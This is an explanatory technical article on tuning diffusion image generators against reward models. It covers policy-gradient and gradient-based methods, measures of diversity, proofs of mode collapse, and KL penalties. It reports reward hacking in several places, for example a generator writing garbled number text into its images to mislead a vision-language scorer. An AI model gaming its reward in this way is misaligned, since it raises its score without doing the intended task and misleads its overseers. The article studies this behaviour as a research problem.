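# Keeping variety in image generators while tuning them on a reward

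## How is an image generator tuned on a reward, and how is its variety measured?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a short text description, the prompt, into a picture. Most are diffusion models or close relatives called flow-matching models. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned images from the internet, which produces the base model. Its pictures cover the range of its training data, including many kinds of images that people find ugly or irrelevant. Developers therefore often tune the base model further so that its pictures score higher on a reward model, a second network that assigns each image a number as a stand-in for human judgement. This raises the scores, but with enough tuning the generator tends to produce nearly the same picture every time it is given the same prompt. This loss of variety is called collapse.

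### From noise to picture

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and cleans it up in a fixed series of denoising steps, typically 25 to 50 in experiments on reward tuning. To train the network for this, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon .$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to $T$ (practically pure noise), and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $\sigma_t$ grows. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and outputs a guess at the noise, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of that guess. Generation then runs the other way. The program draws $x_T$ at random, uses the predicted noise to work out a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. In the standard sampler every step is itself a random draw, from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes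 from the network and whose width $s_t$ is fixed in advance:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,s_t^2 I\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the experiments in this field, does all this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder produces the pixels at the end.

The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the initial noise $x_T$ and, with the standard sampler, the noise added at every later step. With deterministic samplers, such as the DDIM method that *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes in its survey, $x_T$ is the only source of randomness. With both kinds of sampler, the same weights, prompt and seed give the same image. So if a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the seed, the differences among the images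 show how varied the model's output is for one prompt, and this is the variety that reward tuning puts at risk.

The model receives the prompt at every step as a set of vectors from a text encoder. Generators usually amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which computes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, then combines them as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ with $w$ above 1. Strong guidance makes images for one prompt more alike even in an untuned model, so a fair comparison of tuning methods has to hold $w$ constant.

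Flow matching keeps the same two endpoints, noise and image, but changes what the network predicts between them. In its common form, the training point lies on a straight line between the image $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$. To make an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back in small steps. These steps add no noise, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness. One family of tuning methods, however, works only if the steps themselves are random.

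### The reward models

Four scoring networks are often used. The simplest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear function applied to the output of CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into a common vector space. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10, and that the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. The predictor takes only the image as input, so a generator can raise this score while ignoring the prompt.

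PickScore does take the prompt into account. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed their own prompts, got two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. They then tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices. The score is the inner product of the text vector and the image vector times a learned constant, and training pushes it higher for the image the user chose. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired trained annotators to rate images for 8,878 real user prompts on match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank them. The rankings yielded 136,892 pairs, which the team used to train the ImageReward network. It is built on BLIP, which, like CLIP, joins text and images. The fourth reward, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), also comes from human choices between pairs of generated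 images for the same prompt.

On held-out choices from their own users, Kirstain and colleagues measured the accuracy of these stand-ins at 70.5% for PickScore, 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for the aesthetic predictor, which is the level of random guessing (ties earn half points, which lifts chance above 50%). Human experts scored 68.0%, but PickScore's "superhuman" result should be read with caution, since the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind when typing the prompt. The test set also comes from the same application as PickScore's training data, which probably raises its score slightly. Even so, all the scores are low. People disagree about pictures, and a network that gives everyone the same ranking can't reflect that. *Pick-a-Pic* keeps each user's choices together, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this grouping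 to fit separate preferences for 631 of the most active users.

### Two ways to push the weights

Suppose the reward $r(x_0,c)$ can be any number at all, even the size of the image file. Black and colleagues showed how to tune on it with a policy gradient, that is, by making the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more probable. Their method is denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). It treats each denoising step as a decision: the situation is the current noisy image together with the prompt and the step number, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the picture is finished. One round goes like this:

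1. Generate a batch of images (256 in their experiments) and keep all the intermediate stages.
2. Score the finished images. For each prompt, subtract the running average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a below-average image gets a negative number.
3. Move the weights in the direction

$$\hat r\;\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the image's adjusted score from step 2.

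4. Generate a new batch with the new weights.

Step 3 uses the probabilities of single sampling steps because nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly. Each sampling step is a Gaussian, so its log-probability is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2s_t^2$ plus a constant. Raising it moves the network's mean toward the step the sampler took. If the image scored below average, the update lowers the log-probability and moves the mean away from that step. The more effective variant of DDPO makes four such updates per batch and clips them to keep the probabilities close to those that produced the batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later related method, scores each image against others made for the same prompt. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) describes both methods.

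DDPO uses only the reward model's score. This wastes information, because all four reward models above are differentiable, which means one can also compute how the score would change with every pixel. Direct reward backpropagation passes this gradient back through the denoising steps to update the image generator's weights.

Xu and colleagues did this with reward feedback learning (ReFL). They found that ImageReward's scores for half-finished images were uniformly low during the first 15 of 40 steps and reliably separated good images from bad ones only after about step 30. So ReFL runs the generator without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40, then estimates the finished image in one step by solving the mixing formula for the clean image, which gives $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sigma_t\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. It scores this estimate and sends the gradient back through that one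 step. Xu and colleagues also kept some of the original training loss on captioned images to slow overfitting.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, went further with DRaFT, short for direct reward fine-tuning. It generates the complete image, scores it, and can backpropagate through all 50 steps. The full gradient sometimes exploded, and a version that backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps learned better. $K=1$ gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. This is surprising because Xu and colleagues had found that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. The two teams' training set-ups differ in enough ways that it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

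To save memory, DRaFT does not touch the original weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a learned correction next to it:

$$h=W_0x+BAx .$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ its output. $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but a low rank. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-4 correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in $W_0$. $BA$ holds every change made by tuning, so one can later shrink it, remove it or add it to another correction.

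Using gradients makes tuning faster. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the same 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. But they also saw DRaFT lose variety, as the pictures improved at first and then converged on a few very similar high-scoring ones. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) later compared DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT on the aesthetic score and found that all three lost variety. DDPO also scored lower than the other two.

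### Spread among the images for one prompt

The most direct way to measure variety is to make $n$ images for one prompt from different seeds and average the distance between every pair:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

The measured variety depends heavily on the distance $d$. Pixel differences match human perception poorly, so researchers compare the internal activations of a trained network instead. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares them position by position, so it responds strongly to layout and texture. DreamSim uses features tuned on human judgements of which of two images looks more like a third, and it comes closer to people's sense of when two pictures are basically the same.

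The choice of distance measure affects how severe a loss of variety appears. Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with several methods, allowing each the same limited number of true scores. Mean LPIPS distance was 29% lower for the method with the least variety than for the one with the most (0.36 versus 0.51). On the same runs, mean DreamSim distance was 56% lower (0.24 versus 0.54).

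The Vendi score answers a slightly different question: how many different images are there, effectively? One fills an $n\times n$ matrix with the similarities of all pairs (1 for identical images, 0 for entirely unlike ones), divides it by $n$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is 1 for ten identical images and 10 for ten entirely unlike ones. If a model generates two entirely unlike pictures five times each, the score is 2, the number of distinct pictures. The mean pairwise distance for the same set is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ten images that all differ moderately could have the same mean.

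These measures don't require a base model for comparison. They also don't measure quality, so ten botched images count as varied if they differ from one another. The measures do depend partly on style. When Black and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth out what was left, and images with empty backgrounds have fewer places to differ.

### Closeness to the base model

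Other measures track how far the tuned model's images have moved from the base model's. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made 50 images for each of 40 complicated prompts, with the same seeds for both models, and passed them through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. Each model's images then form a cloud of points, so measuring the change requires a way to compare the two clouds.

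The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

An FID of zero means that the clouds match in both respects. FID was first used to measure realism by comparing generated images with real photographs, but it does this poorly. Kirstain and colleagues had people compare nine generators on everyday captions and found that FID's ranking correlated negatively with human preference (−0.900), while PickScore's correlated positively (0.917). When the reference is the base model, a low FID means that little has changed, which may be good or bad depending on what changed.

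Recall measures coverage as the share of the base model's points that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around the tuned model's points. Each sphere is centred on one of the tuned model's points and reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them (Jena and colleagues use $k=10$). If the tuned model has stopped producing some kind of image, the base model's points for that kind lie outside all the spheres, and recall drops.

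Both measures work poorly when tuning changes the style. In a simple example, the base model's images form a round cloud of points in the plane, centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. Tuning the model in two ways gives two new models. The first makes everything look like an oil painting but is otherwise as varied as before, so its cloud keeps its shape and size and moves 3 units to the right. The second keeps the old style but has collapsed, so its cloud is still centred on the origin but has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

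The oil-painting model has an FID of $3^2=9$, all of it from the shifted mean. The collapsed model has a lower, and therefore better, FID of $2\times(2-0.5)^2=4.5$, even though the oil-painting model has lost no variety. Recall has a similar weakness, because it is zero once a shift has completely separated the clouds, however wide the tuned cloud is. Yet developers usually want tuning to shift the style.

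Jena and colleagues propose the spectral distance to get around this. It throws away the position and orientation of the clouds and compares only how far each one stretches along its own principal axes. Those lengths are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices, in order of size:

$$\mathrm{SCD}=\sum_i\big(\lambda_1^{(i)}-\lambda_2^{(i)}\big)^2 .$$

In the example, the base model's eigenvalues are 4 and 4. The oil paintings have the same eigenvalues and get a distance of 0, while the collapsed model, with 0.25 and 0.25, gets about 28, so the measure ranks the two correctly. A second version compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that halving an eigenvalue counts the same on a long axis as on a short one.

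The spectral distance also has limitations. It squares the difference, so it penalizes a tuned model even for becoming *more* varied than the base model. Since it ignores orientation, a model could in principle lose all its variety in poses, gain an equal amount in background colours, and still score a perfect 0. With at most 2,000 images in 2,048 dimensions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the logarithmic version has to leave them out or pad them.

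FID, recall and the spectral distance share a more general problem when researchers pool images over many prompts. Differences between prompts can hide the loss of differences between seeds. For example, a model that draws the same fox and the same lighthouse whatever the seed still produces two distant points in the pooled data. Per-prompt spread is therefore the safer measure of collapse in the strict sense, and the distances to the base model are more useful as a secondary check.

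### Collapse and reward hacking

In reward hacking, the trained reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This often happens together with collapse, and some papers use one name for both. Clark and colleagues, and later Jena and colleagues, use "reward hacking" to mean a loss of diversity. Kang and colleagues separate the two, calling them "semantic collapse", where images no longer fit their prompts, and "diversity collapse".

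Reward hacking and loss of variety can each occur without the other. Black and colleagues tuned a generator to draw a given number of animals. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator began to write something like the number into the picture, for example "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, which misled the vision-language model. This is reward hacking, since the generator did not get better at counting, but it can happen even when the images differ from each other. A generator can also lose variety without reward hacking. It might respond to "a fox" with the same excellent fox every time. Each image would deserve its score, and a human judge who saw them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

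Hacking and collapse also need different checks. A second reward model not used in training can reveal hacking. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and also tracked the aesthetic score, the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park". Checks that score images one at a time cannot detect collapse, however good the second scorer is.

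Kang and colleagues' limited-budget experiment hints that a generator can stop matching its prompts without losing much variety. A policy-gradient method with a penalty for leaving the base model ended with an average ImageReward of −1.35, against 1.14 for one version of their own method, so its pictures had largely stopped matching the prompts. Yet its variety, measured by mean LPIPS distance, was almost the same (0.47 against 0.49). The evidence is weak because there were only three training runs per method, the standard deviation of that −1.35 was 1.30, and the gap in variety was wider when measured by DreamSim (0.44 against 0.53).

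Researchers disagree about whether the reward model causes collapse. Clark and colleagues saw collapse as a sign of "deficiencies in existing rewards", which better reward models might fix. But Jena and colleagues give a short proof that maximizing the average reward without constraining the model leads to a single image per prompt, even if the reward is flawless.

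## Why does maximizing a reward destroy variety?

DDPO and DRaFT both train the generator to maximize the average reward of its images, and that average has no term for variety. Suppose a reward model gives 6.0 to a fox in snow and 5.9 to a fox in a meadow, and the generator draws each half the time. The average is 5.95. Shifting one percent of the images from the meadow to the snow raises the average by 0.001, and so does each further one percent, until no meadow images are left.

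Jena and colleagues state as a lemma that if a generator can produce any distribution of images, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-reward image for the prompt.

### The proof

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ for one fixed prompt. The task is to maximize $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, where $p$ can't be negative and has to integrate to 1. The usual way to handle the second condition is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\nu$ that acts as a price on probability. The expression to maximize becomes

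$$\int p(x)\,\big[r(x)-\nu\big]\,dx+\nu .$$

1. Adding a little probability at image $x$ changes the expression in proportion to $r(x)-\nu$. At an ordinary maximum this would be zero for every image, which could only happen if all images had the same reward. So the solution has to lie at the edge of the permitted range, with $p(x)=0$ for many images.
2. The price $\nu$ can't be lower than the highest reward. If it were, some image would have a positive bracket, and piling probability onto it would raise the expression without limit.
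3. Nor can $\nu$ be higher than the highest reward. Every bracket would then be negative, the best choice would be $p(x)=0$ everywhere, and the total could not be 1.
4. So $\nu$ equals the highest reward. Any image with a lower reward has a negative bracket and gets no probability.

If only one image $x^*$ has the highest reward, maximizing the reward leaves $p(x)=\delta(x-x^*)$, a Dirac delta that puts all the probability on $x^*$. The proof doesn't depend on the tuning algorithm or on what the reward measures, so it holds whether the reward is file size or a perfect model of human taste.

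### Ties, limited networks and limited training

The lemma assumes a unique best image, an unrestricted distribution and training that reaches the optimum. Real tuning can break all of these assumptions.

If several images share the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal, from equal shares to everything on one. Jena and colleagues still expect little variety because they assume that the reward is not "flat" at its maximum, that is, that only isolated images reach the top score. This assumption matters because if people liked a thousand fox pictures equally well, and the reward model gave them all the top score, a generator that drew all thousand would be just as optimal as one that drew only one of them.

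Training may not find the varied optimum, though. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a model that picks one outcome from a list and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j ,$$

where $a_i$ is how far the reward of $i$ lies above the current average. Two tied outcomes have the same $a$, so as long as it is positive, the more probable one pulls further ahead. It turns up more often during training and therefore collects more of the upward updates. In a small grid world with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness.

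The drift weakens as training goes on, because once the worse outcomes are nearly gone, the tied ones are barely above average and $a$ approaches zero. This result is only suggestive for images, since an image generator doesn't have a separate adjustable number for each outcome. But something similar happens in language models. The essay *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes a model that got a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences tie for the top score, and repeating the word earns nothing extra. The model still ended up with very little variety, putting "Paris" into its text as often as it could.

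Limits on what a generator can produce don't necessarily prevent collapse. No real network can produce every distribution, and LoRA narrows the options further by allowing only low-rank changes to the weights, but variety still collapsed in Jena and colleagues' experiments. They used DRaFT and LoRA to tune Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor of the original model, on PickScore for four hours on eight GPUs. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the base model varied the pose and the background from seed to seed, and the tuned model lost this variation. They report similar losses of variety for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for HPSv2 as the reward. A likely reason is that a low-rank change to the weights is enough to make the model draw nearly the same picture from every seed.

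The lemma also describes only the end point of training, not how quickly variety falls. Stopping sooner keeps some variety, but the decline can begin well before it is obvious. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the DreamSim features of a generator's images at several points during GRPO training, and the area the features covered shrank steadily.

### Is the reward or the objective at fault?

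Jena and colleagues wrote their lemma in reply to Clark and colleagues, who had blamed the reward models and suggested that methods as fast as DRaFT could help researchers find and fix the models' faults. The reply is that a better reward would only change which image scores highest. Jena and colleagues apply the same argument to Clark and colleagues' attempt to switch off parts of the reward model at random, since this amounts to maximizing a different, averaged reward. Liu and colleagues also mainly blame the objective. So does the "Paris" essay, which argues that even if one text is the best, nobody would want a language model that produces only that text.

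The lemma implies that as long as one image scores highest, making the reward model more accurate can't protect variety at the optimum. The reward's faults still matter, because they determine whether the surviving image is a good one, and they probably also create many of the score differences that drive the collapse. PickScore often disagrees with the user's choice, so a small gap between two high-scoring pictures may be an accident of the network rather than a difference anyone would notice. Maximization favors the higher-scoring picture either way. A reward model that gave equal scores to equally good pictures would remove this pressure, although Sinha and colleagues' result suggests that equal scores alone might not be enough to preserve variety.

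One can also accept the lemma and still blame the reward. A commenter on the "Paris" essay argues that anyone who wants ten different samples should build that into the reward, so that an output scores lower the more it resembles earlier ones. The lemma doesn't cover such a reward, because the proof assumes each image has a fixed score $r(x)$ that doesn't depend on other images. On this view, Clark and colleagues were right that the reward is deficient, but the deficiency is that it scores images one at a time.

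The same commenter doubts that collapse is always bad, since a system that has to choose an action should choose the best one. That makes sense for a decision-maker but less so for an image generator, because people often ask for several pictures in order to pick one, and copies of the best picture would give them no choice.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The standard remedy keeps the per-image reward and adds a cost for moving away from the base model. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

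$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} ,$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (The sum treats images as a finite list, and for an image generator the cost has to be approximated step by step.) The new objective is

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) ,$$

where the KL weight $\beta$ sets how much reward a given departure has to earn. Finding the best $p$ takes only some rearranging, which Liu and colleagues write out in full. Since $r(x)=\beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

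$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} .$$

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own total, $Z=\sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper distribution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad J(p)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z .$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise. So $J$ is highest when $p=p^*$. The tilted distribution $p^*$ is the base model's probability for each image multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the total is 1.

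As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the spike in Jena and colleagues' lemma if there is one best image and the base model can produce it. If several images tie for the best score, they have the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so they keep their proportions from the base model whatever the value of $\beta$. The drift toward one of several tied outcomes therefore comes from maximizing the reward alone, since the penalty pulls their proportions back to those of the base model.

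### Four kinds of fox

Suppose for the prompt "a fox" the base model draws photographs 40% of the time, cartoons 30%, watercolours 20% and oil paintings 10%. The reward model gives every photograph 5.0, cartoon 5.2, watercolour 5.5 and oil painting 6.0. The table shows the base model and the tilted distribution at three KL weights. The last column shows the Vendi score if pictures of the same kind are treated as identical and pictures of different kinds as completely dissimilar.

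| | Photo | Cartoon | Watercolour | Oil | Average reward | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.26 | 3.6 |
| KL weight 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 5.37 | 4.0 |
| KL weight 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 5.71 | 3.0 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 5.99 | 1.1 |

With a KL weight of 1, the tuned model is *more* varied than the base model, because the kinds that are rare in the base model have the higher scores and the tilt raises their share. If the scores were reversed, with 6.0 for photographs and 5.0 for oil paintings, the same weight would raise the share of photographs from 40% to 56% and reduce variety.

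With a weight of 0.1, oil paintings take about 98.6%. Nothing has gone wrong in the optimization here. The model has reached the exact optimum of an objective that includes a penalty for leaving the base model, and it has still collapsed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this argument for language models, using the ratio between any two outputs:

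$$\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta} .$$

The odds between two outputs depend exponentially on their reward gap divided by $\beta$, so a small gap has a large effect when $\beta$ is small. Oil paintings score half a point more than watercolours, which multiplies their odds against watercolours by 1.6 at weight 1 and by 148 at weight 0.1. If oil paintings scored 5.5 instead of 6.0, their share at weight 0.1 would be only 31%. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with a weight of 0.001, which they describe as common for language models. If two outputs are equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 0.1, tuning at that weight makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

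The formula also gives the weight at which a rare, high-scoring kind overtakes a common one. For oil paintings and photographs it is $(6.0-5.0)/\log(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.72. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on a small model with two high-reward regions, where the less rewarding region was more common in the base model. They calculated that the preference would switch at a weight of about 0.13, and in training it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

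The penalty does not prevent this because it is small even for a total collapse. Suppose the model drew only oil paintings, which make up a tenth of the base model's images, and kept the base model's variety among them. The KL divergence would be $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.3$. At weight 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 points, while the average reward rises by 0.74. At weight 1, it would subtract 2.3 points, and the collapse would lower the total score. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on language models, explains that this form of the KL divergence penalizes a model for producing outputs that the base model rarely produces, but not for dropping outputs that the base model does produce. Even if the model collapsed in the same way onto a kind that makes up one in a million of the base model's images, the divergence would be only about 14.

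*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every option a probability above zero, as long as the base model does. This looks like a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, but the result also holds for the last row of the table, where a photograph turns up about once in 5,600 images, so someone who asks for ten pictures of a fox will almost certainly not get a photograph.

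The effect of a KL weight therefore depends on the scale of the reward. The formula uses only the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight. The LAION aesthetic predictor and PickScore use different scales, so the same weight can preserve variety with one and allow collapse with the other.

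## How does a penalty for leaving the base model work, and what does it cost?

To penalize a generator for leaving the base model, a training program has to compute how far it has gone. The KL divergence in the previous section compares the probabilities that two models give to the same finished output. A language model can supply such a number, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. A diffusion model can arrive at the same picture $x_0$ by countless routes through the noisy stages $x_T,\dots,x_1$, and the probability of the picture is the total over all of them:

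$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T .$$

Each factor is a simple Gaussian, but its mean comes out of a neural network, and nobody can work out the integral.

### A sum over denoising steps

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, get around this by comparing the routes instead of the pictures. Their argument has three steps.

1. The finished picture is one part of the route. Throwing away the other parts can't make two models easier to tell apart, so the divergence between their pictures is at most the divergence between their routes.
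2. The probability of a route is a product over denoising steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per step. Both models draw the starting noise $x_T$ from the same Gaussian, so the starting noise adds nothing.
3. Averaging each term over the noisy images that the tuned model visits turns it into an ordinary KL divergence between two single denoising steps.

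This gives the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big],$$

with the prompt $c$ left out to save space. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, work out what lies between the two sides. It is the average divergence between the routes by which the two models would have reached the same picture. So if tuning changed only the routes and left the distribution of pictures as it was, the true divergence would be zero and the sum would still be positive.

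The terms on the right are easy to compute. Both steps are Gaussians with the same width $s_t$, and for two such Gaussians the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s_t^2$. The mean is a fixed multiple of the current noisy image minus a fixed multiple $b_t$ of the predicted noise. Both models start the step from the same noisy image, so that part cancels and only the noise predictions remain:

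$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2s_t^2}=\frac{b_t^2}{2s_t^2}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2 .$$

In practice, the program runs the tuned and base networks on the same noisy image and squares the difference between their outputs. This adds a pass through the base network at every penalized step. With LoRA, the program doesn't need a second copy of the weights, since leaving out the correction $BA$ recovers the base model.

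Small changes spread over the whole image can add much more to the penalty than the loss of three kinds of picture out of four. Stable Diffusion's compressed image consists of 16,384 numbers. If tuning moves the mean of every one of them by 1% of the step's width, each step adds $16{,}384\times0.01^2/2\approx0.8$ to the sum, and 50 steps add about 41. In the fox example, a complete collapse onto oil paintings gave a divergence between finished pictures of only 2.3.

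### DPOK's objective and algorithm

DPOK stands for diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization. It maximizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[a\,r(x_0,c)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}_t\Big],$$

where $a$ is a weight on the reward. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate ten images with the current weights and keep all the noisy stages.
2. Score the finished images with ImageReward.
3. Compute the update direction from the stored stages:

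$$a\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)-\beta\sum_t\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}_t .$$

4. Update the LoRA weights five times, with clipping like DDPO's, and generate new images.

The first sum is a policy gradient like DDPO's, which Black and colleagues developed independently at about the same time. The second sum pulls the generator's noise predictions back toward the base model's for every noisy image the generator produced.

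This is only part of the objective's gradient. Changing the weights also changes which noisy images the generator produces along the way, so the full gradient has another term that steers early steps away from images where later steps will differ from the base model's. Fan and colleagues omit this term because it takes a lot of computation, and they report that training works well without it.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and generated 50 images from each model. Without the penalty, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. The penalized model scored well on ImageReward, which it was trained on, and on the aesthetic predictor, which was not used in its training. They also tuned one model on 104 everyday captions and another on 183 prompts from a test set called DrawBench. Average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the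 captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on DrawBench, and the aesthetic score rose by 0.04 on both. Neither of these two models had an unpenalized version for comparison, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed. The experiments measured image quality and fit to the prompt, but not how much the images varied across seeds.

The weights were also very small. In the single-prompt runs, $a$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.01, which gives the same optimum as an ordinary reward with a KL weight of 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same weight in their extreme example. In both cases, a model at the optimum would draw almost only its top-scoring pictures. Any variety DPOK kept was probably due more to stopping training after 20,000 images than to the penalty.

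### A much heavier penalty

Deng and colleagues tried weights over a wider range, with a different training method called proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP). It starts from the tilted distribution, applied to whole routes. At the optimum, every route satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{route})}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{route})}=\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}-\log Z .$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, but it is the same for all routes that start from one prompt. PRDP generates several images per prompt, takes them in pairs and subtracts one image's equation from the other's, which removes $Z$. It then trains the model by least squares to make the difference between the two log-ratios equal to the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 makes this target a hundred times smaller, so the model has to change less to reach it.

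The PRDP paper tested its penalty by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, with 45 animal names as prompts. This score ignores the prompt, so a model can do well on it without drawing the right animal. After 250 rounds of 512 images, DDPO, which has no penalty, drew similar pictures whatever the animal. PRDP with a penalty weight of 0.1 did the same, and its aesthetic score was even higher than DDPO's. As the weight increased, the images scored higher on HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account and weren't used in training. With a weight of 10, the tuned model had a clearly better aesthetic score than the base model and still drew the animal in the prompt.

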